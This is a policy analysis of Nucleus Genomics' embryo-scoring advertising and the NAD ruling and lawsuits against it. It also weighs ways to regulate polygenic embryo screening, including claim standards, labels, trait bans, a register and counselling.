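In November 2025 Nucleus placed more than a thousand advertisements in the New York subway, although it could not offer its services in the state, according to TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics subway ad blitz triggers fraud allegations and a competitor lawsuit* (2025). New York's permit rule is a plausible reason it could not. In its slogan, Nucleus invited passengers to have their best baby. It charged $8,999 for up to 20 embryos, up from $5,999 at the launch that June, according to Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*. Nucleus also sells a $30,000 package, IVF+, that includes full DNA scans of both parents.

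One Nucleus advertisement stated that "IQ is 50% genetic". That is a defensible estimate of how much genes contribute to differences in IQ between people, but Nucleus's own model explains a much smaller share of those differences. A passenger who took the poster as a guide to the test would have greatly overestimated how well it predicts IQ.

The campaign also reached people who didn't need IVF. The 2025 blog post *Nucleus Genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* objects to marketing elective IVF for trait selection because the likely gain seems small.

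Nucleus presents itself as supplying information without recommending which embryo to transfer. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, defends the service as "the parents' right to know" in CBS News' *Nucleus Genomics CEO explains how "genetic optimization" tools help parents select traits*. This position has legal advantages, because a company that told a patient which embryo to use might seem to be practising medicine, while one that only supplies information can compare itself to a publisher, as Google did in India.

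The advertising undermines the position. A company that promises a "best baby" and then shows parents their embryos' scores side by side gives them a strong hint, even if it never names an embryo, and the experiment by Awad and colleagues suggests that many would act on it. When Coast FM raised the charge of eugenics, Sadeghi, the founder, said that "best" meant reducing the risk of disease and that height was there for parents who were interested, but that is hard to reconcile with the poster about IQ.

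### Complaints and lawsuits up to December 2026

The most direct action against an embryo-scoring company came from the advertising industry's system of self-regulation. On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division (NAD), which investigates advertisements under that system, recommended that Nucleus change advertising implying that it could accurately identify which embryo would grow up to have the highest IQ, according to a news report that Simplify reprints. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) adds that the decision also covered disease risk, height and eye colour. NAD judged the message that the advertisements conveyed, so the fact that Nucleus leaves the choice to parents did not change the outcome.

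Nucleus said it would appeal, and no result seems to have become public by early December. Later in September the press reported the company's claim of a 14-point IQ gain, so the decision doesn't appear to have made it more cautious.

NAD can't fine anyone, but it can refer a company that won't cooperate to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the government agency that polices false advertising. In March 2020 it referred the maker of a fertility bracelet after the company declined to confirm it would comply (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Advertising Claims Made by Ava Science*, 2020). In August 2025 it referred a longevity clinic (Nexis Newswire, *National Advertising Division Refers Next Health Executive Physical Health-Related Claims*, 2025).

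The FTC's powers have recently become less certain. *The Ad Standard* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, explains that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled an order the agency had made against a false advertiser through its own administrative process. The FTC can still take an advertiser to court, but that is slower and costs more.

Private lawsuits have so far concentrated on the older chromosome test, PGT-A. In October 2024 patients sued the testing company Natera, alleging that it had falsely advertised its test as 99% accurate and as a way to improve the chance of a healthy pregnancy. Truth in Advertising's *Petersen et al. v. Natera, Inc* lists the case as pending. In *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction Inc. et al* (2026), a class action filed in March, patients allege that they each spent thousands of dollars because Genomic Prediction misrepresented its chromosome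 test.

A fertility clinic chain defeated a case of this kind in Colorado. The judge found that none of the patients claimed their own tests had been inaccurate or had caused a miscarriage or failed pregnancy, according to Law360's *Fertility Chain Beats Suit Alleging Bogus Embryo Test Claims*. If other courts reason this way, buyers of polygenic scores will struggle to sue. The sibling with the higher polygenic score for IQ often has the lower IQ, so a disappointing result doesn't prove that the test was inaccurate. Parents who paid to avoid diabetes might have to wait fifty years to learn whether their child develops it.

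A law firm has invited customers of Nucleus and Orchid to come forward in a notice titled *Nucleus and Orchid Embryo Testing Investigation*, which is not itself a lawsuit. TBPN Digest reports that critics accused Nucleus of using AI-generated customer testimonials and plagiarised white papers, and it also mentions a lawsuit involving a competitor. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

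National Law Review's *The Intersection of Genetics and Law* (2025) suggests that parents could sue for negligence, breach of contract or misrepresentation if a prediction proves wrong or an unintended trait appears. It advises companies to protect themselves with consent forms and thorough counselling. This advice may lead sellers to inform buyers better, but a long consent form can also protect a company whose posters are misleading.

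### Standards for claims and labels

A regulator could start by requiring evidence for each claim a seller makes. *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (BBB National Programs, 2026) gives an example. The National Advertising Division (NAD) found that Viome had a reasonable basis for saying its test could detect biological markers associated with early mouth and throat cancer. But it asked Viome to change or drop messages about diagnosing cancer and claims comparing the test's sensitivity with that of other tests. Similarly, an embryo screening company might have good evidence that its score is associated with IQ, but none that the score can identify which embryo would become the child with the highest IQ.

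Such a standard would stop sellers from using inflated promises to attract couples who wouldn't otherwise have paid. It wouldn't restrict accurate scores, even for controversial traits, and sellers with better predictors might welcome it.

Standard labels would go further by specifying which numbers a seller must report. The figures should be based on data from siblings, use the average embryo as the baseline and give the absolute change in risk. The table applies these rules to three claims.

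| What the seller advertised | What the label would state |
|---|---|
| Genomic Prediction: 38% lower risk of type 2 diabetes with five embryos | 27% lower between siblings. If the usual risk is 10%, it falls to 7.3%, or one case avoided for every 37 couples |
| Nucleus: 14 IQ points | About 7 points above the average of ten embryos, or 5 with five embryos |
| Nucleus: "IQ is 50% genetic" | The company's model explains about 19% of the differences between people |

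The sibling figure for diabetes is Herasight's estimate, so an independent body would have to confirm it. A label would also need separate figures for each ancestry, because a single average would mislead parents without European ancestry.

Timing also matters, since Furrer and colleagues found much lower approval of screening among people who saw a list of concerns first. A label in the final report, which a couple sees after paying, will probably have little effect. The regulator could require the figures in the advertisement itself, though a subway poster has little room for them.

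Labels address misunderstanding, but some couples will understand the numbers and still want the best-scoring of five embryos. Labels also don't reach couples who run an open-weights model at home or buy from a foreign website with no office in the United States.

### Limits on the traits for sale

A government could instead ban companies from selling predictions of IQ, height or appearance while allowing disease scores. This would end the open market in those predictions, and it would be easier to enforce than India's ban on doctors revealing fetal sex, because a company can't sell predictions of a trait widely without naming the trait in public. Investors would also be reluctant to fund an illegal product.

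Sellers could respond with substitutes, such as a score for years of education or for the risk of low IQ. A seller could also follow the rule, as Genomic Prediction did, while its customers took their raw data to a company that did not. The rule would therefore have to cover any seller who scores the data, not just the laboratory that produced it. In the United States, companies would also argue that a ban on accurate predictions violates freedom of speech. That argument would be stronger than Google's was in India, because American courts protect truthful advertising.

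Sales across borders weaken any national limit, but an American limit would matter more than most. Couples in Britain have used a company in the United States to get IQ predictions. American clinics also treat patients from countries with stricter rules. Nucleus Genomics' *Fertility Institute of Hawaii Joins Nucleus IVF+ Network* announces a partnership with a Honolulu clinic that serves families from Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and Australia probably don't permit polygenic selection. If the United States closed its market, these patients would lose their nearest large supplier.

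The business could then move elsewhere. Scoring needs only a data file, and Nucleus already has joint ventures in India and the Middle East, including Jordan. China had a similar problem with Hong Kong's laboratories, but couriers had to smuggle tubes of blood to them, while embryo data can be emailed across a border.

Online platforms could reduce these foreign sales. Google checked whether pharmacies that wanted to advertise were accredited, which is a better model than India's list of phrases. A platform could accept advertisements for embryo scores only from sellers that a regulator had approved. This would not affect news articles, research or ordinary search results. It would also not affect forums or word of mouth, through which a determined couple may still find a seller.

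### A public register and counselling

Checking accreditation requires a public list of approved sellers and tests. New York already publishes something similar. *Luminary Genetics*, an entry from the state health department's Wadsworth Center laboratory, lists a California company, its method for checking embryos' chromosomes, the cells it uses and the test's status, "Approved". An entry for a polygenic score would also need the model's version, the data behind it and its accuracy in comparing siblings. Nucleus changed its models in September 2026, and without version numbers parents couldn't tell whether a published test applied to the score they had bought.

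A more ambitious measure would be a register of outcomes, in which clinics would report which embryos they scored, which one they transferred and how the child fared. Researchers would need it to learn whether biopsies harm embryos, how many couples have IVF only for the scores, and what parents choose when they see the results. It would also give regulators evidence of selection that birth statistics can't provide. Researchers don't need a register to find out whether scores predict IQ or diabetes, because they can already test that on adult siblings.

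The register would miss scores calculated at home or by foreign companies unless parents reported them. Most couples would not report a score if doing so could stop them from using their preferred embryo, as it might in Britain. The children would also become research subjects before they could consent, and diseases of old age would take decades to appear.

Of these measures, only counselling can help couples whatever route they took. Nucleus made it optional at launch. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticised that decision because the results are so confusing, and raised the concern that parents would reject healthy embryos whose scores seemed too low. A counsellor could explain that a low rank among five sibling embryos often reflects a tiny difference in risk.

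A rule could require every seller to provide a session before the sale, with a counsellor whom the seller doesn't employ. Foreign companies could ignore the rule, but a clinic or public health service could offer the same advice to couples who had bought scores abroad. Couples would have to disclose the purchase, so the offer would work only if disclosure carried no penalty. Such an offer conflicts with the British approach, which gives clinics a reason not to ask whether couples have bought scores.
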